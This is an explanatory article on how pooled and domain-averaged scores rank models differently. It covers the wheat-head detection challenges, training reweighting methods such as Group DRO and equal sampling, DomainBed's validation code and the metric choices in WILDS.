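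Standard augmentation plus Mixup scored 0.032 higher than the baseline on pooled accuracy but 0.015 lower on domain-averaged accuracy. The recipe with the highest pooled accuracy did not have the highest domain-averaged accuracy.

If the domains are the four sources in the table above, and the recipe lost equally on the three small ones, the two differences imply that it gained about 0.052 on utokyo_1 and lost about 0.037 on each of the others. The real losses were probably less even.

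David and colleagues nevertheless describe the conclusions from the two scores as similar. That may be fair for the general pattern, but a team choosing one recipe from the table would choose a different one depending on which score it used. The difference of 0.015 is also small, and because training involves chance, another run could change the result. This reversal is therefore better evidence that the scores can disagree than that Mixup harms performance on small domains.

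### Did the selected model work in new fields?

David and colleagues ran a better test of the competition by trying its chosen model on 27 further sub-datasets from fields that were not part of it. The model beat the baseline by 0.05 on average, but scored higher in only 16 of the 27.

If the model and the baseline were equally likely to win each sub-dataset, the model would still win 16 or more about 22 per cent of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence that the model was better in a typical new field. The average is more encouraging and implies that the gains were larger than the losses. If each sub-dataset counts once in that average, the model's gains in the 16 it won must have averaged at least 0.08. For a breeder with a single field, the 11 sub-datasets where the model did not improve on the baseline matter as much as the average.

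The result in the 2023 account is more favourable to OverFeat. David and colleagues retrained it on the larger 2021 training set and scored it at the single threshold of 0.5. It was more accurate than the baseline on every field session in the 2021 dataset. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the training data, threshold and test fields were all different.

David's thesis also gives the retrained models' errors in counting heads for each domain. Ten of these domains come from the 2020 test set, which the 2021 edition split into more domains. The table shows the relative error, which is the typical counting error as a fraction of the average count, so lower is better.

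| Domain | Images | Baseline | Second place 2020 | Winner 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utokyo_1 | 538 | 0.193 | **0.068** | 0.146 |
| Utokyo_2 | 456 | 0.233 | **0.070** | 0.156 |
| Utokyo_3 | 120 | 0.511 | **0.246** | 0.308 |
| NAU_1 | 20 | **0.239** | 0.291 | 0.472 |
| UQ_1 | 22 | 0.319 | 0.443 | **0.235** |
| UQ_2 | 16 | 2.015 | **0.271** | 1.128 |
| UQ_3 | 14 | 0.245 | 0.333 | **0.210** |
| UQ_4 | 30 | 0.264 | 0.275 | **0.122** |
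| UQ_5 | 30 | 0.351 | 0.563 | **0.141** |
| UQ_6 | 30 | **0.180** | 0.288 | 0.224 |

The first two rows are the old utokyo_1. The 2020 model's error there is about a third of the baseline's and less than half of the 2021 winner's. Its error is larger than the baseline's on the Chinese domain and five of the six Australian domains. The exception is UQ_2, where 16 images contain only 39 heads, so a few false boxes produce a very large relative error.

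Without UQ_2, the 2020 model has a mean error of 0.12 and the baseline 0.25 when each domain is weighted by its number of images. When the nine domains count equally, the errors are 0.29 and 0.28, so the 2020 model's advantage disappears once the Japanese images lose their extra weight. If UQ_2 is added with equal weight, the 2020 model is well ahead again, at 0.28 against 0.46, because the baseline fails on UQ_2's 16 images.

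This is the pattern one would expect if competitors had adapted their methods to the dominant source. David retrained the model on European images, but he used the competitors' code, which presumably preserved choices they had made with the 2020 leaderboard in mind. But the model also counts well on a Canadian domain and several French ones, so adaptation to Tsukuba can't be the whole explanation. Its counting error is larger than the baseline's on 13 of the 18 test domains of 2021.

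A detector can also count correctly by accident if its false boxes make up for the heads it misses. The baseline draws many false boxes, while the 2020 model draws few but misses about as many heads as the baseline. This is how the 2020 model can be more accurate than the baseline on every session and still count worse on most test sessions.

### The 2021 challenge

The organisers changed the score for the second competition. David, Serouart and colleagues (2021) explain in *Global Wheat Head Detection 2021* that averaging over all the images had artificially increased the influence of the largest sources, giving utokyo_1 as the example. According to the 2023 account, the Tokyo images had created an "overfit" artefact.

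AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the new competition, called the new score Average Domain Accuracy. It is the domain-averaged accuracy defined earlier, with a single overlap threshold of 0.5. An image without wheat heads scores 1 if the entry draws no boxes and 0 if it draws any. The test file given to competitors listed each image's domain.

The score was only one of several changes.

| | 2020 | 2021 |
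|---|---|---|
| Images in the dataset | about 4,700 | 6,515 |
| Test domains | 4 sources | 18 sessions |
| Largest domain's share of the test images | 78% | 11% |
| Effective number of test domains | 1.6 | about 15 |
| Public and private test images | random parts of the same sources | separate sessions |
| Overlap threshold | average of six, from 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Final score | mean over images | mean over domains |
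| Participants | 2,245 | 432 |
| Prizes | 15,000 dollars | 4,000 dollars |

The shares for 2021 come from the image counts listed for each session. These counts add up to 1,287 and the preprint by David and colleagues gives a total of 1,373, but the difference is too small to matter here.

The three best entries scored 0.700, 0.695 and 0.695. The baseline, a standard object detector called Faster R-CNN, scored 0.474 in the 2023 account and 0.492 in the 2021 dataset paper. The winner's score can't be compared with DungNB's 0.690 from the year before, because the images and thresholds were different.

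The comparison in the 2023 account is fairer because the models were trained on the same 2021 data. The 2021 winner was more accurate than OverFeat on every test session except one in Arizona and one in China. Its accuracy also fell less between the training and test sessions. The 2021 competition, with 432 participants, had therefore produced a more robust model than the one with 2,245.

Most of the rebalancing came from the choice of images, and the image counts suggest that the new score had little direct effect on the final ranking. The 18 domains had an effective number of about 15, so the pooled score would have been nearly balanced as well. By the formula given earlier, if a model's lead varied as much across domains as in 2020 and was equally correlated with domain size, the two scores would differ by only about a third as much as they did then.

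The new score probably mattered more on the public leaderboard. Three quarters of the public images still came from the University of Tokyo's sources, so a pooled score would again have encouraged competitors to focus on them. Averaging over domains removed that incentive but encouraged competitors to focus on the 142 old Australian images instead, because these now formed six of the 11 public domains and carried more than half of the weight.

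Other changes could also explain the better model. The training data came from 18 sessions and covered every stage from first head emergence to maturity. Competitors could no longer tune their entries on images from the same sources as the final test. Scoring used a single, looser threshold, so finding a head mattered more than matching the exact edges of its box. In 2021, both the winner and one of the joint runners-up used YOLOv5, a popular detector that Kaggle's licence rules had barred from the 2020 competition.

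The comparison also favours the 2021 winner, because it used the score, threshold and kind of test that the winner's designers had aimed for, whereas OverFeat's designers had aimed for the 2020 rules. David and colleagues add that luck may have played a part, since the datasets were limited in size and training involves randomness. Isolating the effect of the score would require running two competitions that differed only in the score, or at least letting the same teams choose their final entries under each score.

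For future competitions, the organisers advise using 10 to 15 domains. If these are equal in size, each has 7 to 10 per cent of the weight. Their sizes also matter, because if one of ten domains holds 78 per cent of the images, the effective number of domains under a pooled score is still about 1.6.

### Do wheat researchers still average over domains?

The 2021 dataset paper recommends that later studies keep the domain-averaged score so that their results remain comparable. It offers two splits of the data, one from the competition and one for the WILDS collection, and both keep each session whole. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 have not followed the scoring recommendation.

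Most report *average precision* instead. A program puts the predicted boxes from all the images into one list, sorts them by the detector's confidence, and measures how precision changes as it accepts more of them. Sources with many wheat heads therefore count for more. As with pooled AUC, the result also depends on whether the detector's confidence means the same thing in every source.

*FoMo4Wheat* (2025), which presents a large general-purpose model for wheat images, uses conventional average precision on the 2020 dataset. Lin, Xiao and Lin (2025), in *YOLOv8-FDA*, use the 2021 dataset but split it 8:1:1 into training, validation and test images, and report a single average precision of 84.9 per cent. No session dominates the 2021 dataset, which has an effective number of about 18 domains. Unless the split keeps each session's images together, the model trains on images from nearly every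 session it is tested on, which is a greater problem here than dominance by one session.

In *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026) set aside the wheat images from the University of Tokyo and Nanjing Agricultural University as a test set and divided the remaining images at random into training and validation sets. The validation scores overstated how accurate the detectors were on images from the two universities. A small detector had an average precision of 80.0 on the validation images and 61.5 on the test images, and a larger one had 82.5 and 70.0.

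The paper warns that aggregate scores can hide errors on small groups, yet it reports only one combined score for its two test sources, Tokyo and Nanjing. If the researchers used the 2020 edition of the dataset, which they cite, 98 per cent of the test images came from Tokyo. If they used the 2021 edition, about 84 per cent did. Their own training method raised the small detector's test score from 62.5 to 68.0, but its accuracy on the Nanjing images could still have fallen.

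Other studies have kept part of the original design. *BBoxCut* (2025), which tests a method for training detectors to find hidden wheat heads, keeps the split of 18 training, 11 validation and 18 test domains. In *Oriented feature pyramid network for small and dense wheat heads detection* (2024), Yu, Chen and colleagues took 100 images from each of seven sources, which balanced the sources without changing how the score is calculated. They then split the 700 images at random, so the test set included no new sources.

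A companion dataset, GWFSS, asks models to label each pixel as head, stem, leaf or background. Its 2025 competition used nine domains for training and validation, according to *First Place Solution to the MLCAS 2025 GWFSS Challenge* (2025). The test set was 110 images from one other domain. With only one test domain, pooled and domain-averaged scores are identical, and the ranking depends entirely on how well each model performs on that domain.

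## Does training on pooled data favour the largest domain as well?

The largest domain can influence a model before anyone tests it. Most developers train a model by *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which means adjusting it to make its average loss over all the training examples as low as possible. The loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Let $\ell$ be the loss on one example, $L_d$ the mean loss on domain $d$, and $w_d$ the domain's share of the training examples. ERM looks for the model $f$ that minimises

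$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)=\sum_{d=1}^{D} w_d\,L_d(f)$$

This is the same kind of weighted average as pooled accuracy. In training, however, the weights affect the model itself, not only its score. If the four invented hospitals supply training images in the same proportions as before (80, 10, 6 and 4), hospital A can outweigh the other three, as it did in the pooled score.

### When does the imbalance change the model?

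Suppose a model has one adjustable setting, $\theta$, whose best value is 0 at hospital A and 1 at the other three, perhaps because their scanners produce brighter images. If the loss is the squared distance between $\theta$ and the best value, ERM chooses the mean of the best values, weighted by each hospital's share of the data, which is 0.2. The loss is then 0.04 at A and 0.64 at each of the others.

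This trade-off arises only when the hospitals need different settings and the model is too limited to fit them all. A model with a separate setting for each hospital could reach zero loss at all four, and the shares would no longer matter. In general, a model that has the lowest possible loss in every domain also minimises the weighted sum for any positive weights.

Even a flexible model needs enough training to fit every hospital. Suppose it has a separate setting for each hospital and is trained in small steps down the slope of the loss. Each setting then moves towards its best value at a speed proportional to that hospital's share of the data. By the time A's setting has covered 99 per cent of the distance, D's has covered only 21 per cent. If training stopped then, the model would fit D badly, even though it could have fitted D well with more training. Short training runs are common in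 research on domain generalisation. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) found in *ERM++* that standard training settings often led researchers to evaluate models that were still improving.

A low training loss in every domain doesn't guarantee good performance on new examples from those domains. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) shows this with synthetic data. One feature always indicates the right class, while a misleading feature is easier to learn but indicates the right class only for most examples. The ERM model used the misleading feature for the majority and used random noise to memorise the exceptions, so it did badly on new exceptions.

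The mix of labels within each domain matters too. Yang, Wang and Katabi (2022), in *On Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Recognition, Imbalanced Domain Generalization and Beyond*, trained an image classifier by ERM on digits from two datasets that look quite different, and varied how many examples of each digit came from each dataset. Accuracy was 90.5 per cent when every digit was equally common in both datasets, and lowest when some digits were common in one and rare in the other. In the second case, the classifier could reduce its loss by telling the datasets apart, much as the pneumonia classifier could by recognising the hospital, and giving the two datasets equal weight would not have removed that shortcut.

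To find out whether a model has failed to fit its training domains, one can look at its error on each of them. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, start with this error and then look for three other causes of failure on unseen domains:

- The model's internal features may not separate the classes in the new domains.
- The features may separate them, but only with a different decision rule from the one that works on the training domains.
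- One rule may work for both, but training may have found another.

The main cause varied with the method, the dataset and the length of training. If the error on every training domain is already low, reweighting those domains can't lower that error much further, but may still change which features the model learns.

### Domain size in model selection

Developers usually train several versions of a model with different *hyperparameters*, which are settings such as the learning rate that training doesn't adjust, and save each version at several points, called *checkpoints*. After training, they keep the checkpoint that scores best on a *validation set* of labelled examples held back from training. If they pool the validation examples, the largest domain also has the most influence on this choice. If models X and Y were two checkpoints and the 1,000 hospital images were the validation set,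 pooled accuracy would select X and domain-averaged accuracy would select Y.

In DomainBed, a widely used software package for comparing domain generalisation methods, the accuracy calculation in the code differs from the written description. The package's "training-domain validation" rule holds back 20 per cent of each training domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes pooling these subsets and choosing the model with the highest accuracy on the combined set. The 2021 conference version (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) also specifies accuracy on "the union of validation subsets". Both descriptions mean pooled accuracy, but Facebook's *model_selection.py*, which implements the rule, calculates the accuracy on each training domain and takes the plain mean, which is domain-averaged accuracy.

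The discrepancy is harmless when the domains are equal in size, as in DomainBed's set of rotated digits. When they are unequal, a researcher who follows the paper instead of running the code may select a different model, probably one that does better on the largest training domain. The code described here dates from May 2024, but the published results came from an earlier version, which may have used a different rule.

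DomainBed also offers leave-one-domain-out validation, which applies the leave-one-dataset-out procedure described earlier to the training domains. Each domain counts once under this rule in both the paper and the code. In the 2021 experiments, ERM's mean accuracy over seven datasets was 66.6 per cent with training-domain validation and 63.2 per cent with leave-one-domain-out validation. About three fifths of that difference came from one artificial dataset, in which the link between a digit's colour and its label reverses in one domain.

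### Three ways to change the training weights

To reduce the influence of the largest domain, developers can replace the shares $w_d$ with other weights $p_d$ and minimise $\sum_d p_d L_d(f)$.

**Equal sampling** sets $p_d = 1/D$. At each step, the training program picks a domain with equal probability, then picks an example from it. Developers can also use *subsampling*, which means discarding examples until every domain is as small as the smallest one.

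**Power-law sampling** is a compromise between pooled and equal weights. The program picks domain $d$ with probability

$$p_d = \frac{n_d^{\alpha}}{\sum_{k} n_k^{\alpha}}, \qquad 0<\alpha<1$$

where $n_d$ is the number of training examples in the domain. An exponent of 1 would give pooled training and an exponent of 0 equal sampling. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and 800, 100, 60 and 40 training images, hospital A's weight falls from 80 to 54 per cent and D's rises from 4 to 12 per cent. Developers of multilingual language models often use this method to give more weight to languages with little text without repeating the same text too often.

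**Group DRO**, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, ignores size and minimises the loss of whichever domain has the highest loss:

$$\min_f \max_d L_d(f) \;=\; \min_f \max_{q}\sum_{d} q_d\,L_d(f)$$

The weights $q_d$ are non-negative and sum to 1. In practice, the program starts with equal weights and repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the current loss $L_d$ on a batch of examples from each domain.
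2. Multiply each $q_d$ by $e^{\eta L_d}$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
3. Adjust the model to reduce $\sum_d q_d L_d$.

When $\eta = 0.01$ and one domain's loss stays one unit above another's, the first domain's weight relative to the second grows by about 1 per cent at each step, or by a factor of 2.7 over 100 steps. If the largest domain is also the hardest, Group DRO can give it more weight than equal sampling does.

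The methods choose different values of $\theta$ in the simple hospital model.

| Training method | Weight of hospital A | Chosen $\theta$ | Loss at A | Loss at each other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled (ERM) | 0.80 | 0.20 | **0.04** | 0.64 |
| Power law, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Group DRO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Equal sampling | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.56 | **0.06** |

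With equal sampling, the model performs worst on hospital A, because the other three hospitals agree with each other and together have 75 per cent of the weight. This is a poor result if most future patients attend A.

Weighting a tiny domain heavily can also cause *overfitting*, in which a model learns accidental details of its training examples that don't hold for new ones. Suppose every training step uses 32 images from each hospital. Over 5,000 steps, the model processes each of A's 800 images about 200 times and each of D's 40 images about 4,000 times, so it has many more chances to memorise D's.

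We can roughly measure the information lost by applying the formula for the effective number of domains to individual images. With equal sampling, the training loss is about as noisy as an average over 302 equally weighted images, compared with 1,000 for pooled training and 685 for a power law with $\alpha = 0.5$. Subsampling would keep only 160 images.

### Does rebalancing work in practice?

Idrissi and colleagues compared these methods on four standard datasets, two of images and two of text. Their groups are combinations of a class and another attribute, not sources. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are the smallest of the four groups, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. A model can do well overall by associating blond hair with women, so they measured accuracy on the worst group, the one on which the model was least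 accurate. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 combinations of hyperparameters, ran each five times, and selected models by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

| Worst-group accuracy, per cent | CelebA (hair colour) | Waterbirds (bird type) | MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | CivilComments (toxic comments) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | **72.0** | 78.4 |
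| Subsampling of groups | 85.6 | **89.1** | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | **86.9** | 87.1 | **78.0** | 69.9 | **80.5** |

All three remedies beat ERM on every dataset. Group DRO has a higher mean than the other two only because of its result on MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, it averages 81.3 per cent, the same as equal sampling and slightly less than subsampling.

Subsampling works surprisingly well, given that reducing every CelebA group to 1,387 images discards about 97 per cent of the training data. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a theoretical explanation for support vector machines, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples of each. A large group contains more extreme examples, which can push the boundary towards a small group. If extreme values are common enough, discarding data until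 the groups are equal in size reduces the error on the worst group.

Discarding data doesn't always help, though. When Idrissi and colleagues equalised the classes instead of the groups, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments fell to 51.2 per cent, ten points lower than with ERM.

In the synthetic example, equal sampling of groups solved the problem only if the researchers stopped training at the right time, because the model then began to overfit and its worst-group accuracy fell. With subsampling, accuracy remained stable. A likely reason is that weighting the groups loses its effect once a model has fitted every training example. Group DRO has a related weakness, because it sets each group's weight from its training loss. Once a model has memorised a small group, that group's loss and weight fall, even if the model still does badly on new members of the group.

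Yang and colleagues extended rebalancing to combinations of domain and class. Their method, BoDA, adds a term to the loss that pulls together the model's internal features for the same class across domains and pushes apart those for different classes. It divides the distances for each example by the number of training examples with the same domain and class, so that common combinations don't dominate the term. BoDA outperformed 20 other algorithms on five benchmarks whose test sets were balanced over these combinations. Adding it to a leading domain generalisation method also improved accuracy on unseen domains. This was early evidence that imbalanced training data affects domain generalisation as well as performance on rare groups.

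*Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead weights the training domains at prediction time. Its method, LADDER, first trains a network to separate an image's content from its style, counting each training domain equally. It then fixes the network and trains one classifier per domain. Given unlabelled images from a new domain, LADDER measures how far their style is from that of each training domain. It combines the classifiers of the $K$ nearest domains, giving domain $e$ a weight proportional to $\exp(-d_e/\tau)$, where $d_e$ is the distance and $\tau$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. A large training domain therefore gets no extra weight for its size.

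Jiang and colleagues tested LADDER on two WILDS tasks, training each method five times. Worst-region accuracy applies only to the satellite task, and the location average covers camera sites with at least 50 test images.

| Per cent | ERM | LADDER's classifiers, equally weighted | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite land use: overall accuracy | 46.7 | 49.7 | **50.2** |
| Satellite land use: worst-region accuracy | 30.7 | 30.5 | **31.5** |
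| Wildlife cameras: overall accuracy | 42.3 | 44.4 | **61.7** |
| Wildlife cameras: average over locations | 33.3 | 34.1 | **50.0** |
| Wildlife cameras: F1 averaged over species | 11.2 | 4.5 | **11.6** |

On the satellite images, most of the gain in overall accuracy remains when the classifiers have equal weights, so that part doesn't come from matching styles. Accuracy in the worst region rose by only 0.8 points, less than the variation between ERM's five runs. Style matching mattered much more on the wildlife photographs, where it added 17 points to overall accuracy. But F1 averaged over species was barely higher than ERM's, which suggests that the gain was mostly on common animals. A rival method, ARM-CML, had lower overall accuracy (54.1 per cent) but a higher F1 (14.7). LADDER had an advantage over ERM in this comparison because it used unlabelled images from the new domain.

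### Why does tuned ERM often match special methods?

DomainBed is the best-known evidence against special training methods. In the 2021 experiments, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 58,000 models to compare 14 algorithms on unseen domains. With training-domain validation, ERM averaged 66.6 per cent, Group DRO 64.8 and the best method, CORAL, 67.5. CORAL trains a model to have similar internal features in every domain. With leave-one-domain-out validation, its lead over ERM grew to 1.8 points, although Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote that no method gained more than one point under any selection rule. None of the improvements over ERM was statistically significant.

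More than half of Group DRO's deficit came from DomainNet, a collection of photographs, paintings, sketches and other kinds of picture. In the 2020 results, Group DRO was less accurate than ERM on all six DomainNet domains, so its lower average there didn't come with better accuracy on a difficult domain.

Better tuning can improve ERM further. Teterwak and colleagues trained for longer, used the validation data for a final round of training, started from a better pretrained network and averaged the model's parameters during training. Accuracy on five datasets rose by more than 5 per cent over standard ERM and exceeded the best previous methods by about 1 per cent. *Understanding Domain Generalization*, a study of mislabelled training data, found that special methods resisted misleading patterns better than ERM in synthetic experiments, but this did not necessarily make them more accurate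 on real benchmarks.

However, the ERM in DomainBed is not ordinary pooled training. At every step, each algorithm receives one batch of examples from every training domain, and Teterwak and colleagues point out that ERM thereby oversamples small domains to balance their sizes. The formula in the DomainBed paper averages over examples, but the program in effect minimises

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} L_d(f)$$

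ERM in DomainBed therefore already uses equal sampling, the simplest of the remedies. Its strong results are evidence against more complicated methods, but they don't show that pooled training works as well as equal sampling.

The results of Idrissi and colleagues are compatible with this. They compared rebalancing with pooled ERM and measured performance on the worst group among those in the training data, whereas DomainBed measures average accuracy on domains absent from training. Rebalancing can improve performance on a rare group without helping on a new domain, because the new domain may differ from all the training domains in ways that no weighting of them would correct.

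### What can a better metric fix?

A better metric can change which model a team selects, but it can't improve the candidates. Suppose a team trains several versions of the simple hospital model on pooled data, with settings ranging from 0.18 to 0.22. Domain-averaged validation would select 0.22, which still has a loss of 0.61 at each small hospital. Retraining with equal sampling would reduce that loss to 0.06.

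Idrissi and colleagues measured the effects of selection and training separately. They chose models by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, then repeated the selection using average accuracy.

| Training method | Worst-group accuracy after selection by average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy after selection by worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.9 | 73.5 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 61.2 | 78.4 |
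| Subsampling of groups | **68.4** | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 65.6 | **80.5** |

For ERM, changing only the selection rule raised worst-group accuracy by 15.6 points, more than twice the further gain from replacing ERM with Group DRO. The ERM runs had therefore already produced models that did much better on the worst group than those chosen by average accuracy. A better metric helps most when the candidate models differ widely in worst-group accuracy, and trying 50 combinations of hyperparameters made such differences more likely.

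Over time, a metric can also influence which models developers build, because they keep the methods that raise their scores. The wheat organisers could only re-rank existing detectors when they rescored the 2020 entries, but they announced a domain-averaged score before the 2021 competition, which gave competitors a reason to train different ones.

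## Which scores give small domains more weight, and do they pick different models?

Several scores give small domains more weight than pooled accuracy does, and they can favour different models.

| Score | Formula | What raises it most | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-averaged accuracy | $\frac{1}{D}\sum_d a_d$ | A gain in any domain | Domain size |
| Class-averaged accuracy | $\frac{1}{C}\sum_c r_c$ | Finding members of rare classes | Which domain they come from |
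| Macro F1 | $\frac{1}{C}\sum_c \frac{2\,TP_c}{P_c+\hat{P}_c}$ | Finding rare classes with few false alarms | Which domain they come from |
| Cell average | $\frac{1}{DC}\sum_d\sum_c r_{dc}$ | Finding rare classes in small domains | The size of each cell |
| Worst-domain accuracy | $\min_d a_d$ | A gain in the weakest domain | All other domains |
| 10th percentile | $q_{0.1}(a_1,\dots,a_D)$ | Gains in domains near the bottom tenth | How bad the very worst domains are |
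| Geometric mean | $\left(\prod_d a_d\right)^{1/D}$ | Gains where accuracy is low | Domain size |
| Average rank | $\frac{1}{D}\sum_d \text{rank}_d$ | Overtaking rivals in many domains | The size of each lead |

A cell is one class within one domain, and $r_{dc}$ is the recall in that cell. For macro F1, $TP_c$ is the number of correct predictions of class $c$, $P_c$ is the number of examples in that class, and $\hat{P}_c$ is the number the model assigns to it. The percentile $q_{0.1}$ is the accuracy that a tenth of the domains fall below. Average rank is the mean of a model's ranks across the domains, so lower is better.

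Hospital model Y beats model X on every one of these scores that depends only on the per-domain accuracies, so the comparison below uses four invented models that the scores rank differently. The hospitals again supply 800, 100, 60 and 40 images.

| | J | K | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at hospital A | 94 | 85 | 84 | 80 |
| Accuracy at hospital B | 60 | 90 | 80 | 72 |
| Accuracy at hospital C | 60 | 88 | 80 | 70 |
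| Accuracy at hospital D | 40 | 45 | 62 | 70 |
| Pooled accuracy | **86.4** | 84.1 | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Domain-averaged accuracy | 63.5 | **77.0** | 76.5 | 73.0 |
| Average rank | 3.25 | **1.75** | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| Geometric mean | 60.7 | 74.2 | **76.0** | 72.9 |
| Worst-domain accuracy | 40 | 45 | 62 | **70** |

Each model comes first on at least one score. K has a slightly higher domain average than L because it leads by a total of 19 points at hospitals A, B and C and trails by 17 at D. L has the higher geometric mean, which depends on ratios. L's accuracy at D is 1.38 times K's, while K's ratios to L at the other three hospitals multiply to only 1.25. A point gained in a domain with 10 per cent accuracy raises the geometric mean about as much as nine points in a domain with 90 per cent. A model that gets everything wrong in one domain has a geometric mean of zero.

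With average rank, the order of two models can depend on which other models are compared. Suppose that three poor models join the comparison, each with 50 per cent accuracy at every hospital. They rank below L at every hospital and below K at A, B and C, but above K at D. K's average rank worsens from 1.75 to 2.5 while L's stays at 2.25, which puts L ahead of K even though neither model's accuracy has changed.

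### Why class weighting doesn't replace domain weighting

Class-averaged accuracy pools the domains before it calculates each recall. If $n_{dc}$ is the number of examples in a cell and $n_c$ the number in the whole class, then

$$A_{\text{class}} = \sum_d\sum_c \frac{1}{C}\,\frac{n_{dc}}{n_c}\,r_{dc}$$

A domain's weight is therefore its average share of each class. A domain that supplies 80 per cent of every class keeps 80 per cent of the weight, even if some classes are rare.

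Suppose a model finds 90 per cent of the tumours and recognises 92 per cent of the healthy tissue at hospital A, but only 30 and 60 per cent at each of the smaller hospitals. In the first column of the next table, 10 per cent of the images from every hospital show tumour. In the second, the smaller hospitals are cancer centres, where 80 per cent of the images show tumour, compared with 5 per cent at A.

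| | Same tumour rate everywhere | Tumours mostly at small hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| A's weight in pooled accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| A's weight in class-averaged accuracy | **80%** | **57.5%** |
| Pooled accuracy | 84.8 | 80.7 |
| Class-averaged accuracy | 81.8 | 66.2 |
| Domain-averaged accuracy | 65.7 | 50.0 |
| Cell average | 56.5 | 56.5 |

With equal tumour rates, class averaging gives a tumour image nine times the weight of a healthy one but leaves hospital A's weight unchanged. In the second case it reduces A's weight because A supplies only 20 per cent of the tumours. Class averaging can therefore reduce a large domain's dominance only when the rare classes come disproportionately from the small domains. The cell average is the same in both columns because it depends only on the recalls, not on the number of images used to compute them.

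Macro F1 also pools the domains, but it penalises false alarms more heavily than class-averaged accuracy does. Suppose a species has ten photographs in a test set of thousands, and a model labels 40 photographs as that species, eight of them correctly. The model's recall for the species is 80 per cent, but its F1 is only 16/50, or 32 per cent. The 32 false alarms would hardly affect class-averaged accuracy if they came from a class with thousands of members.

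Measuring accuracy by cell can reveal errors that measuring it by domain or class alone does not. Koh and colleagues use cells for one of the WILDS tasks, detecting toxic comments on news articles. Each of the eight domains contains the comments that mention a particular identity, such as Christian, Muslim or Black. Each domain has a toxic and a non-toxic cell, and the score is the accuracy in the worst of these 16 cells. Two identities could have the same overall accuracy even if the model's errors were mostly missed toxic comments for one and wrongly flagged harmless comments for the other.

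One of the tested models, for example, has an accuracy of about 90 per cent on comments that mention Christians, calculated from the published recalls and comment counts. This is its highest accuracy for any identity. But only 9 per cent of those comments are toxic, and the model identifies just 69.2 per cent of the toxic ones, the lowest recall of all 16 cells. Its average accuracy over the whole test set is 90.2 per cent, while its cell average is about 78 per cent.

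But cells quickly become small. Koh and colleagues merged several identities so that each cell would contain at least 500 comments. Cells would not work at all for the wildlife task in WILDS. Its test set has 42,791 photographs from 48 cameras, and the dataset has 182 classes, so the 8,736 cells would average fewer than five photographs each. Most would probably be empty, since few species live near every camera.

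### The choices made for WILDS

Koh and colleagues chose a different score for almost every dataset, usually after consulting people who work in the field.

| Task | Domain | Main score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting wheat heads | Field session | Domain average | Sessions differ greatly in size |
| Identifying wildlife | Camera | Macro F1 | Endangered species are rare in the photographs |
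| Classifying land use from satellite images | Year and world region | Worst region | Models should work equally well in regions with little data |
| Estimating wealth from satellite images | Country, urban or rural | Lower of the urban and rural correlations | Telling towns from countryside inflates the overall correlation |
| Detecting toxic comments | Identity mentioned | Worst cell | Missed toxicity and false alarms both matter |
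| Predicting star ratings from reviews | Reviewer | 10th percentile of reviewers | Performance should be consistent across users |

The tumour task uses plain accuracy. It needs no correction for domain size because its test images come from a single hospital and half of them show tumour.

For wheat, the team preferred average accuracy across sessions to accuracy on the worst session, because some sessions are intrinsically harder. Its standard detector averaged 49.6 per cent accuracy over 21 sessions, but only 17.9 and 16.0 per cent on two sessions in Arizona, where the photographs have strong contrast and leaves hide many wheat heads. When the team added half of the images from every test session to the training data, the average rose to 63.3 per cent, but accuracy on the two Arizona sessions reached only 48.9 and 34.7 per cent. A worst-session score would have measured little except performance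 at this site.

Using macro F1 instead of accuracy makes a large difference for the wildlife photographs because about 35 per cent of them contain no animal. A program that always answers "empty" would be about 35 per cent accurate, but its macro F1 over 182 classes would be only about 0.3 per cent. Neither score adjusts for the number of photographs from each camera, which ranged from one to 8,494, so neither shows whether a model works at most sites.

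The land-use results show that a model can do well on a small domain. Africa and Oceania have the fewest images of the five regions. The standard model's accuracy was 32.3 per cent for Africa but 59.1 per cent for Oceania, which was the highest for any region. On test images from before 2013, the same period as the training data, Africa had the second-highest accuracy and Europe the lowest. A worst-region score ignores region size, so if the largest region were also the hardest, the score would be the accuracy on that region.

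The wealth task resembles the pneumonia study, in which pooled AUC was higher than the AUC at either hospital. For the standard model, the correlation between predicted and actual wealth was 0.78 overall, but only 0.59 within urban areas and 0.46 within rural ones. Towns are richer than the countryside in all 23 countries, so a model can get a high overall correlation largely by recognising towns.

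The reviews are the clearest evidence that unequal performance is a separate problem from unequal size. The test set contains exactly 75 reviews from each of 1,334 people, so pooled and domain-averaged accuracy are identical. Yet the standard model's accuracy averaged 71.9 per cent, with a 10th percentile of 53.8 across reviewers. About 133 reviewers fall below the 10th percentile, which would be the same if the model got all of their reviews wrong. The 10th percentile also moves in coarse steps, because one review changes a person's accuracy by 1.3 points. The published differences between ERM (53.8), Group DRO (53.3) and CORAL (52.9) are smaller than that.

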